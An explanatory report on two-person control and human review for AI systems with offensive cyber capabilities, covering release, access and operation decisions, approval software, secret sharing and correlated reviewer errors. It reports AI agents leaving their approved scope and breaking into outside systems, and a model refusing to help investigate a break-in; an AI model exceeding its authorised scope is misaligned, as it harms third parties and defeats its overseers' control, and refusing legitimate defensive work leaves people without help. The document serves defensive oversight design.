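# Dual authorisation and human review of AI systems with offensive cyber capabilities

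## What is being approved, and what a second approver is for

Dual authorisation, or two-person control, requires two authorised people to each approve an action before it can proceed. Banks use it for large payments and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. It has become relevant to artificial intelligence because some AI systems can now find flaws in other people's computers and break in through them with little or no human help. Somebody has to decide whether to release such a system outside the company that built it, who may use it, and against which machines. Whether one person should be able to make any of these decisions alone depends on what the decision commits people to and what might go wrong with the person making it.

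### One skill, two uses

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, whether for attack or for authorised testing. Exploiting a weakness means using it to copy data, run one's own code or take control of the machine. Companies pay outsiders to do this to their systems, a service called penetration testing. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes penetration testing from vulnerability assessment, which is usually automatic and lists weaknesses without exploiting them.

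A hired tester and a criminal do much the same work. Both map the network, look for a flaw, write or borrow code that exploits it, and move from one machine to the next. The tester has the owner's consent and finishes with a report, but little of that difference shows in the technique, so a developer that blocks the skill in a model blocks it for both. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, faced this problem after an OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Happe and colleagues recount that its preferred model, Anthropic's Opus, refused to help investigate the break-in because of the model's cyber safeguards. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run.

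Older hacking tools had the same two uses, but they also had limits that AI agents lack. A conventional scanner did the same thing on every run, touched only the targets its operator chose, and took training to use. An agent varies from run to run, may find its own route through a network, and will work for someone who could not do the job by hand. Happe and colleagues argue that security people could cope with any one of these changes, because the remaining limits would compensate, but that all three together cause trouble. An approver can therefore no longer predict what a tool will do just from knowing which tool it is.

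### What AI systems could do by December 2026

In the newest public test, dated 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, a figure from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

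The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services sooner than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also thought that Zero Energy might be better protected than many real company networks.

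Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were new. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale.

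Attackers have such systems too. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a September 2025 campaign in which a group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored used AI agents against about thirty organisations. The agents did 80 to 90% of the work and ran on models more than a year older than those in AISI's test.

### Release, access and operation

Using an AI system's offensive cyber capability against a real target involves three separate decisions. The release decision is whether to make a model, tool or technique available outside the group that built it. The access decision is whether to let a particular person or organisation use a restricted capability. The operation decision is whether to use the capability against a particular real system. These decisions differ enough that a procedure designed for one will usually fit the others badly.

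| | Release | Access | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, sometimes under government orders | The developer, customer by customer | The target's owner and the team running the test |
| How often | A few times a year | Once per customer, then at renewal | Once per test, and again if the plan changes |
| Time to decide | Weeks or months | Days or weeks | Days beforehand, minutes once the test is running |
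| Way back | None for published weights; a developer can withdraw a hosted model | The developer can revoke access, but the customer keeps what it has found | The team can stop midway, but damage already done remains |

Releasing a model and granting access to it can be separate decisions, as Anthropic's latest models show. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore made a single decision to open Fable to everyone, but decides on access to Mythos one applicant at a time.

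How far a developer can withdraw a release depends on its form. A hosted model stays on the developer's machines and customers reach it over the internet, so the developer can switch it off. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) mentions that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) noted Fable 5's return around the start of July. Nobody can recall published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Every copy keeps working, and users can remove its safeguards.

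CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* quotes Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, as saying, "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." This applies to released weights, but it applies to a hosted model only until someone switches the model off.

Open-weight models also limit what restricting a closed model can achieve. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarises an AISI analysis that put open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skill, down from a gap of six to ten months. If that gap holds, a developer that restricts a closed model to vetted customers gives defenders some months before open models catch up. The gap may not hold, since AISI warns that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the most recent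 gains of closed ones.

Access is, in principle, the easiest of the three to reverse. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised security work, and by default accepts requests only from networks it has approved. It can close an account immediately, but that doesn't retrieve an exploit the customer has already written and saved.

Of the things being approved, operations have the shortest timescale. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy would start and finish between an approver leaving work one day and returning the next. Someone can stop a run midway only if they are watching it and have the means to stop it.

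### A test of a power company

Suppose a security firm wants to use a restricted model to test a power company's live network. Part of that network is ordinary office computing. The operational technology, meaning the machines that open and close breakers and protect the power lines, sits behind the office systems.

The release decision came months earlier, when the developer chose to offer the model to outsiders, but only to vetted ones. The people who made that decision had never heard of this firm. The access decision is whether the firm may have an account. The developer's staff can look into who owns the firm, what work it does and how it guards its passwords, but they may never learn the power company's name. The power company and the firm make the operation decision together. They have to agree on the scope of the approval, which includes the targets, methods, time and limits. They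 might allow the agent to attack the office network freely at night, forbid it to send anything to the breakers, and let the control room end the test by telephone.

Each decision depends on the one before it, but approving one does not approve the next. An account with the developer does not give the firm permission to touch a relay. The power company's consent does not make up for a careless decision to grant access, because the firm could use the same account against any other target.

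The stakes in the example are realistic. Happe and colleagues note that even a conventional scanner can have catastrophic effects in a power plant, because the equipment reacts badly to unexpected traffic. AI systems can already navigate such plants. Dragos, an industrial security company, tested a frontier model on a mock power plant and told it almost nothing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The model distinguished the operational equipment from the office machines, then found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that trip a breaker when a power line has a fault.

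### Four things a second approver might stop

Organisations add a second approver to guard against at least four risks: a dishonest insider, an honest mistake, poor judgement under pressure, and a stolen account. They often write the rule as though any second person could guard against all four.

A dishonest insider has legitimate access and knows the procedure. In the power company's case, this could be a tester who adds another firm's address to the target list, or an employee of the developer who approves a friend's shell company without proper checks. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Insider Threats Reshape Cybersecurity Risks in Power Grids* describes a simulation study which found that attackers with inside help could reach the damaging stages in fewer steps than outsiders, and that those steps were more likely to succeed. Fewer steps give others fewer chances to notice the attack,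 and the approval may be one of the last. The second approver should therefore have no stake in the request and no boss in common with the requester, and the requester should have no say in choosing the approver. The approver's willingness to ask who owns an address on the list matters more than great technical skill.

A close colleague may well be the best second approver for catching honest mistakes. Suppose the tester mistypes a range of network addresses and includes a substation. To catch the error, the approver has to know what the addresses refer to and check them against the power company's own records. An honest outsider who doesn't know the addresses would approve the test, and so would an expert who relied on the tester's spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet contains the error.

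Pressure affects even honest and competent approvers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and a firm close to a promised deadline will feel that pressure. A colleague on the same project will feel it too, so it helps to have a second approver who loses nothing by refusing and has enough standing to refuse a client or a director.

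A stolen account is a different problem, because the person named on the request did not make it. According to NCSC figures in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes, including misuse of valid accounts. Studying the request carefully will not help much, since a thief can write a convincing one. The second approver can be junior, or even a friend of the requester. They need their own login on their own device, because a second approval gives no protection if the thief controls both accounts. They also need to ring the requester on a number they already had.

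The tester at the next desk is a good guard against mistakes, a fair one against a stolen account, and a poor one against pressure or a dishonest friend. A control engineer from the power company probably guards against more of these threats. The engineer knows the equipment, works for a different employer and logs in to a different system, but may understand little about how the agent behaves. The grid study similarly found that no technical safeguard substantially reduced every kind of risk, and that the preferred one changed with the mix of threats the researchers assumed. An organisation that wants a second approver has to decide which threat worries it most, or appoint more than one approver.

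A second approver can do little about an organisation that is dishonest from top to bottom. Happe and colleagues stress that human approval protects against accidents by well-meaning operators but not against malicious operators, who can approve their own attacks. A criminal gang could adopt dual authorisation and appoint both approvers. If the security firm in the example were a front, the refusal would have to come from outside it, either from the developer when deciding whether to grant access or from the owner of the firm's real target. With an open-weight model, the developer has no access decision to make.

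The other is the AI system itself. Having two people approve a scope does not keep an agent inside it, as several companies learned in the summer of 2026 when models under test broke into outside systems. Developers are trying to train models to stay in scope. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* advertises a model that stays within the limits researchers set, and IBTimes Australia reports that it strayed in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement but still about one run in 1,400, and the operators of a live power network would want technical barriers as well.

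### What dual authorisation is not

Consultation is weaker than dual authorisation, under which an action can't proceed until a second person agrees. If the security firm only has to consult the power company's safety officer, it can go ahead whatever the officer says. Consultation can still catch a mistake, because someone who has made one is usually glad to hear of it, but it won't stop a malicious insider, who will ignore the officer's objection.

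People can easily confuse dual authorisation with separation of duties, which means that whoever requests or prepares an action cannot also approve it. Separation of duties requires only one approver. If the lead tester draws up the list of targets and a manager signs it, the firm has separated the duties but has only one approval. If the lead tester signs it too, the firm has two approvals, but only one from someone who did not draw up the list. The stricter arrangement combines the two rules by requiring two approvers, neither of whom prepared the request.

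Review after the event means someone reads the logs the next morning. It causes no delay, may deter an insider who expects to be found out, and suits access decisions fairly well because the developer can still cut the customer off. It comes too late if the weights are already public or the agent has already opened a breaker.

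## How a two-person control works, step by step

An organisation that wants two approvals before an action needs locks or software that block the action until both are given. A written rule isn't enough, because a dishonest or hurried person can ignore it. People who get around the locks or software usually do so through a step the designers left out.

In the earlier example of the security firm and the power company, the firm's lead tester asks to run an AI agent against the power company's office network from 22:00 on Tuesday to 04:00 on Wednesday. The request needs approval from both a manager at the firm who did not prepare the test and a control engineer at the power company.

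### From request to unlocking

The lead tester files a request, and software holds the test pending approval. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers customers this kind of control. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, the software checks that the requester has ordinary permission for the operation, suspends it, and emails the approvers. Their approval is required in addition to the ordinary permission.

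Holding a request for approval achieves nothing if the requester has another way in. Google sends its administrators' sensitive commands through a proxy, an intermediate program that waits for approval from someone in a second group, and its servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies. If the lead tester already has a working login to the power company's network, the firm has no control because the tester can get in without approval.

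The approvers then need an approval package, the fixed set of documents and artefacts they are asked to judge. Here it would contain the list of target addresses, the permitted methods, the hours, the agent's instructions, the model version, and the names of those who can stop the test. AWS shows its approvers who is asking, for what operation, from which account and when, along with the requester's comments. That may be enough for a routine cloud operation, but a control engineer needs to see the target addresses to notice that one belongs to a substation. Without a fixed package, the two approvers may also judge different versions of the plan, with the manager approving Friday's draft and the engineer approving an emailed summary.

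Software identifies the exact contents of the package by calculating a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters derived from those contents. Changing one digit in the target list produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. Each approval refers to the hash rather than the file's name, because otherwise the tester could show the approvers a harmless list, get it approved and then save a different list under the same name. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a similar safeguard in a tool that grants temporary access to cloud systems. The tool puts the requester, reviewer, role, resource and justification into one signed token, so any later change invalidates the signature.

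The firm can hash its own files but not a hosted model, so it can only record the model's version name and trust the developer not to change the model under that name. A hash also cannot determine in advance which steps an agent will take.

Next, each approver must log in separately. A thief with one stolen password then gets only one vote, but an administrator who can reset both passwords can still pose as both approvers. AWS (2026) addressed this in February by emailing each approver a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes for their vote to count. The code helps only if the same administrator can't read the approvers' email, and in a small firm one person may well manage both logins and email. The power company's engineer is a better safeguard, since nobody at the security firm can reset the engineer's password.

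The software also has to check that neither approver is the requester and that the two approvers are different people. Without this check, the lead tester could approve the test alone. Comparing account names is not enough, because many administrators have both an everyday account and a privileged one. The check also doesn't make the approver independent. In JIT Access, the requester picks a reviewer from a list of qualified colleagues, so a dishonest requester can pick a friend.

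Once both approvals are in, the software unlocks the action. AWS carries out the operation automatically if the requester still has permission. For the power company's test, the software could recalculate the hash to confirm that the files about to be used are the ones the approvers saw, then issue a temporary login that works only for the listed addresses. If the software only emails the tester to go ahead, the control doesn't prevent the tester from starting without approval.

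Google applies this kind of check to its own software. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that code must meet the company's change-management rules before it can access user data. This limits what one employee, or someone who has stolen that employee's account, can do.

### Expiry, changes and the log

Requests and approvals both need a time limit. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* gives approvers 24 hours to respond and counts silence as refusal. If silence counted as consent, an attacker could get a request approved by filing it on a public holiday, when approvers are away. The approval for the test should end at 04:00 on Wednesday. If the login still worked in March, anyone who stole it could use it, and by then some of the listed addresses may belong to different machines.

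Suppose that at midnight the agent finds a server that is not on the list, and the lead tester wants to include it. Adding the address changes the hash, so the old approvals no longer match and the manager and the engineer have to review the list again. Without that requirement, the test could grow one address at a time into something neither of them would have approved. The requirement also means two telephone calls at midnight, and a firm that wants to avoid them will be tempted to ask for a scope so broad that nothing falls outside it.

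Throughout, the software logs who made the request, which hash each person approved, when they approved it and what then ran. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on how Google limits its engineers' powers, recommends recording each action precisely, down to the hash of an installed configuration. A record that someone opened an administrator's session shows almost nothing about what they did in it. Without a precise log, investigators may be unable to tell whether an agent that damaged a server left its scope or carried out an attack the approvers had allowed.

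A dishonest insider will want to delete that log. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces a US federal control under which an organisation can require two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

The control's own settings need the same protection, because an administrator who can't get a second approval may try to remove the requirement. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the manual for a cloud database, requires every approval policy to include a rule that protects the policy itself. The rule also covers changes to the login system, since someone who controls logins could use them to impersonate an approver. AWS similarly requires the existing approvers to agree before an administrator can replace them or lower the number of votes required.

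### Missile crews and bank clerks

The best-known two-person control guarded the American Minuteman nuclear missiles. Two officers worked in an underground launch centre that nobody could enter alone. According to the National Park Service's *Missileers*, at the start of the shift each officer put a padlock on the metal box containing the launch keys, so neither could open it without the other. When an order came, both had to agree that its code was authentic before they inserted their keys.

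They then had to turn the keys at the same time. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* puts the switches 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. The launch also needed a vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

Each barrier deals with a different way of cheating. The padlocks stop one officer from taking both keys. If an officer gets both keys anyway, perhaps by overpowering a colleague, the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both at once. The outside vote guards against an unauthorised launch by both officers in the capsule, whether they agree or one is forcing the other.

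The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires both members of a pair to have passed a reliability programme, to know the safety requirements of the task, and to be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act promptly. Two people with only interim certification can't form a pair. The two-person rule counts as broken as soon as a lone person could tamper with a weapon, even if they do nothing.

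Only the president could authorise a launch, and the crew had to confirm that the order was authentic but not judge whether it was wise. An AI company could copy this arrangement by requiring two engineers to act together to publish a model's weights, and still leave the release decision to one chief executive.

Banks use the maker-checker rule, under which one employee, the maker, enters a payment and another, the checker, confirms it before the money is sent. The two can work in different places and at different hours. The rule guards against a clerk who pays an accomplice or types an extra zero, provided the checker compares the payment with the invoice and does not just reread the screen. Google Workspace's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) describes the same arrangement in office software, where one administrator starts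 a sensitive change and another approves it.

Maker-checker is a form of separation of duties. Approving an AI agent's test is closer to the checker's job than to the missile officer's, because the approver has to decide whether the request is right rather than match a code.

### The NIST control and the SL5 draft

The usual American wording comes from control AC-3(2) in the security catalogue of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. The control requires an organisation to enforce dual authorisation for whichever privileged commands (those ordinary users may not run) or other actions it specifies.

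NIST says two-person control is meant to reduce the risk from insiders, and advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties so that approvers have less chance to collude. It also advises them to consider the danger of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. At a power company, for example, an engineer may have seconds to disconnect a failing machine.

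An organisation could satisfy AC-3(2) by requiring dual authorisation for one trivial command, and the approvers have to be authorised but not necessarily competent. NIST's control for changes to systems, CM-5(4), is more demanding. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, which reproduces the control, calls for both people to have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what was approved, and makes both accountable for it.

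*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts AC-3(2) to AI companies by reproducing NIST's text and adding its own guidance. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, protection that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The document is a preliminary draft from March 2026 by a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

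Under the draft, companies should focus two-person control on operations involving their most sensitive models and the cryptographic keys that protect them. For any operation on model weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest of five internal clearances. Companies must also enforce the two-person rule technically, either with approval software or by splitting knowledge of a key. Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule partly on the grounds that a company can't investigate its staff as a government can, so it has more reason not to depend on any one of them.

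The draft requires only one of the two approvers to be a custodian, so the other may have had a lighter background check. This seems a weak point in a standard meant to stop foreign intelligence services. However, the draft also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, so that stealing them would take impractically long even if both approvers were corrupt.

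### Splitting a key between people

Unlike a padlock, approval software can carry out the action itself, so anyone who takes control of the software can bypass the two required votes. Splitting a cryptographic key removes this weakness, because the complete key does not exist until two people contribute their parts.

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can split a key between two people by encoding it in a straight line and giving each person one point on that line. Two points determine a line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point, so neither person can work out the key alone. Cutting the key in half would be less secure, because each person would know half the digits and have far fewer left to guess.

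A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Thirteen becomes 2, and −8 becomes 3. Let the secret be 7. A dealer picks a random number from 0 to 10, in this case 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Three custodians receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
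- f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

Any two custodians can recover the secret, which is the value at x = 0. The holders of the shares at x = 1 and x = 2 subtract one share from the other to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the share at x = 1 to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The shares at x = 2 and x = 3 give the same result. Their slope is 5 − 2 = 3, and subtracting it twice from the share at x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

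A custodian might have only the share 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if the secret were 4, the slope would be 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits the share with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any of the eleven slopes. The share therefore gives its holder no information about the secret, however much computing power they have. Real systems do the same arithmetic with very large prime numbers in place of 11.

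Secret sharing protects the key but doesn't control how people use it. If two custodians rebuild the key to load a model for a safety test, the machine they use holds the whole key, and anyone who controls that machine can copy it. The shares also don't record that the custodians agreed to a test and not an upload. A company would also want the hashed approval package, to tie the key's use to a stated purpose.

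### In what order, and how many to choose from

Missile officers act simultaneously, while a maker and a checker act in sequence. Simultaneous action makes it harder for one person to use two people's credentials in turn, and it prevents one approval from becoming outdated before the other is given. But both people must be available at the same time, which is reasonable for a launch crew on shift and awkward for a manager and an engineer at different companies.

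Sequential approval is easier to arrange and lets a specialist check the details before a senior person decides. But the second approver knows that the first has already approved, and may check less carefully. A compromise is to send the package to both at once, let each answer at any time before the deadline, and hide each answer until both are in.

A two-of-two rule names two people and requires both to approve. It fails whenever one of them is ill, is on a plane or has left the company. A two-of-many rule accepts approval from any two people in a larger group. AWS's instructions for protecting backups call for three to twenty approvers and at least two approvals.

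A larger group of approvers is easier to reach but gives an attacker more accounts to steal. To compare the two effects using invented figures, suppose that each approver is available 90% of the time, each account has a 1% chance of being controlled by an attacker, and all these chances are independent.

| Rule | Chance that at least two approvers are available | Chance that an attacker holds at least two accounts |
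|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 81% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| Two of five | 99.95% | 0.1% |
| Two of twenty | Over 99.99% | 1.7% |

When a request needs two approvals, expanding the group from two approvers to three removes most of the delay and weakens security only slightly. With twenty approvers, the chance that an attacker controls two accounts is higher than the 1% chance of controlling a single named approver's account. An organisation with a large group should therefore also require more approvals. One of AWS's examples requires three approvals out of five.

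A list of approvers also becomes outdated as people change jobs or stop reading the emails. If three people leave a two-of-five group, both remaining members must approve every request, and nobody may notice until an urgent one fails. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test requests so that administrators can find unresponsive approvers beforehand.

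### Emergency overrides

Even well-chosen approvers will sometimes be out of reach when waiting is dangerous. An emergency override is a recorded procedure that lets one person act first and be reviewed afterwards. NIST's control AC-3(10) lets specified roles use an audited override under specified conditions, such as a threat to life or to an organisation's critical work. The Air Force permits departures from its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. The team must report them at once, and a war exercise doesn't count as an emergency.

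An emergency override restores the power that the control took away, so a thief with the right account can declare an emergency as easily as its owner can. Barrett and colleagues describe "breakglass" access at Google, which bypasses authorisation completely, and warn that without a culture of careful auditing, people can come to use it every day. They prefer teams to review each use soon afterwards, often at a weekly meeting, because close colleagues are well placed to notice someone repeatedly opening a system they don't need. Frequent use may also mean that the normal procedure is too slow or lacks a necessary tool, in which case the organisation should fix the procedure.

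Much of the need for an override disappears if two people must approve starting or widening an action but one person can stop it. The power company's control room can then end the test by telephone at 01:00 without an override, and the worst a malicious caller can do is waste a night's work. It is harder when a defender needs a restricted model to investigate a break-in while both approvers are asleep. An override limited to the defender's own network for a few hours seems defensible in that case. An override that let one person publish model weights would not be defensible, because nobody can recall the weights after publication.

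### What the software can't check

If every step worked on Tuesday night, the log contains two valid approvals, from different people on different devices, for the same hash and within the time limit. An auditor can conclude that two people approved the test, but not that either of them examined it. Both may have relied on the lead tester's summary and shared its mistakes. The Air Force can require that the second person be able to detect a wrong act, and CM-5(4) can require skill, but locks and signatures can't show whether an approver paid attention. AWS records when each approver responded, so an auditor can spot a vote cast four seconds after the request arrived, but can't tell whether someone who voted after forty minutes spent that time checking the addresses.

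## How much a second reviewer adds

A second approval makes a difference only when the second reviewer refuses a harmful request that the first would have approved. How often that happens depends on how carefully each reviewer checks and how often the two make the same mistakes.

### The chance that both miss

A miss occurs when a reviewer approves a request that should have been refused. Let q be the share of harmful requests that each reviewer misses, and suppose q is 0.2. The figures in this example are illustrative.

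If the two reviewers' misses are independent, one reviewer missing a request doesn't change the chance that the other will miss it. The chance that both miss it is then q × q, or 4%.

Correlated error is the tendency of two reviewers to be wrong about the same cases. Its usual measure is the correlation coefficient ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers who always miss the same requests. To bring ρ into the calculation, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the chance that both miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, here q², plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability q has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), and multiplying two of those gives q(1 − q). So:

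chance that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, this is 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.08. The pair misses 8% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for two independent reviewers and 20% for one reviewer.

If the first reviewer misses a harmful request, the chance that the second also misses it is q + ρ(1 − q), which is the formula above divided by q. Here that is 40%, twice the second reviewer's overall miss rate of 20%. The 40% rate is the relevant one because the second reviewer's vote affects the outcome only when the first has missed the request.

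If two reviewers have the same miss rate, the chance that the second misses a harmful request the first has missed can never fall below ρ, the correlation between their errors, however careful they are. Two reviewers who each miss one harmful request in a thousand would both miss one in a million if their errors were independent. With ρ = 0.25, they both miss about one in 4,000. An organisation that multiplies the two error rates together can therefore underestimate the chance of a joint miss by a factor of hundreds.

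### What happens to 1,000 requests

Reviewers also refuse requests they should have approved. Suppose each wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests. If both must approve and their errors are independent, a legitimate request gets through with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so the pair refuses 9.75% of them. If their errors are positively correlated, they more often refuse the same requests, which lowers the figure to about 8.6% at ρ = 0.25.

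Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and five are harmful. The table gives averages over many such batches, so some entries are fractions of a request.

| Reviewers | Harmful requests approved, out of 5 | Legitimate requests refused, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 1.0 | 50 |
| Two careful reviewers, independent errors | 0.2 | 97 |
| Two careful reviewers, ρ = 0.25 | 0.4 | 85 |
| Two less careful reviewers, each missing 38%, ρ = 0.25 | 1.0 | 85 |

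Adding an independent reviewer stops 0.8 more harmful requests and wrongly refuses 47 more legitimate ones. Adding a correlated reviewer stops 0.6 more and wrongly refuses 35 more. Either way, there are about 59 more mistaken refusals for each additional harmful request stopped, because correlation reduces both effects in the same proportion, at least if it is equally strong for both kinds of error. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful request would do and how easily the mistaken refusals can be corrected.

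The last row of the table shows what happens if having a partner makes each reviewer less careful. With independent errors, the pair is no better than one careful reviewer once each misses about 45% (q² = 0.2). With ρ = 0.25, the break-even point is about 38%. A reviewer who reads the summary but skips the list of target addresses could plausibly miss that many, and the organisation would then have 35 extra false refusals without being any safer.

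Cutting a single reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 8%, perhaps by giving them more time or a clearer approval package, catches as many harmful requests as adding the second reviewer, whose errors correlate with the first's. But it doesn't protect against a dishonest reviewer or a stolen account, so it can replace a second approver only where honest misjudgement is the main worry.

### Why two people make the same mistake

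Reviewers who have never met can still make correlated errors because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of the harmful requests are obvious and nobody misses them, but each reviewer misses 40% of the other half, which are well disguised. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall. Both miss 16% of the disguised half, which is 8% of all harmful requests, the same figure as with ρ = 0.25. A dishonest requester makes this worse by learning which disguises work and using those.

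Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, divides related failures into those in which one failure causes the next and those with a common outside cause. Hiding the reviewers' votes from each other helps to stop one reviewer's mistake from causing the other's, but their mistakes can still be correlated because of what they share.

Hiding reviewers' votes from each other doesn't prevent errors that have a common cause, such as the lead tester's summary in the power company example. If that summary conceals the danger in one harmful request out of ten, adding more reviewers who read only the summary can't bring the miss rate below 10%. Two executives deciding whether to release a model have the same problem if both rely on one evaluation that underestimated what the model can do. Colleagues with the same training tend to know the same checks and have the same gaps, and people with the same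 employer may both suffer if a contract falls through.

Attackers can also coerce both people at once. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and stole £26 million.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The classic test of independence used computer programs. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and taking the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, should have a very low failure rate if the versions fail independently.

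For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each write a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and required each program to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

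Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If these two programs had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together less than once.

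Knight and Leveson blamed the shared faults on the difficulty of the problem, not on the specification, which earlier users had debugged. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Experience did not prevent shared faults, since the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several in common with others.

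The experiment covered one small program, and the paper concludes that redundancy may help less than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Similarly, two approvers can still make the same mistake even if they work in separate rooms for separate employers.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

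Voting still reduced failures. Individual programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their three programs shared a fault. A second approver should likewise be good at catching one person's blunder but poor at catching a mistake that both are inclined to make.

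An organisation will struggle to measure ρ from its own records. In the 1,000-request example, the difference between independent and correlated reviewers is 0.2 of a harmful approval, which nobody could detect in a year's log. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software, experiments cannot establish independence when failures are extremely rare. The organisation could get a rough estimate much sooner by giving both reviewers the same invented requests with known answers.

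### Two AI reviewers

A company might want AI models to review requests, since they are cheap and available at any hour. A second AI reviewer adds little if it runs on the same underlying model as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. For two closely related models from Meta, the figure was 97%.

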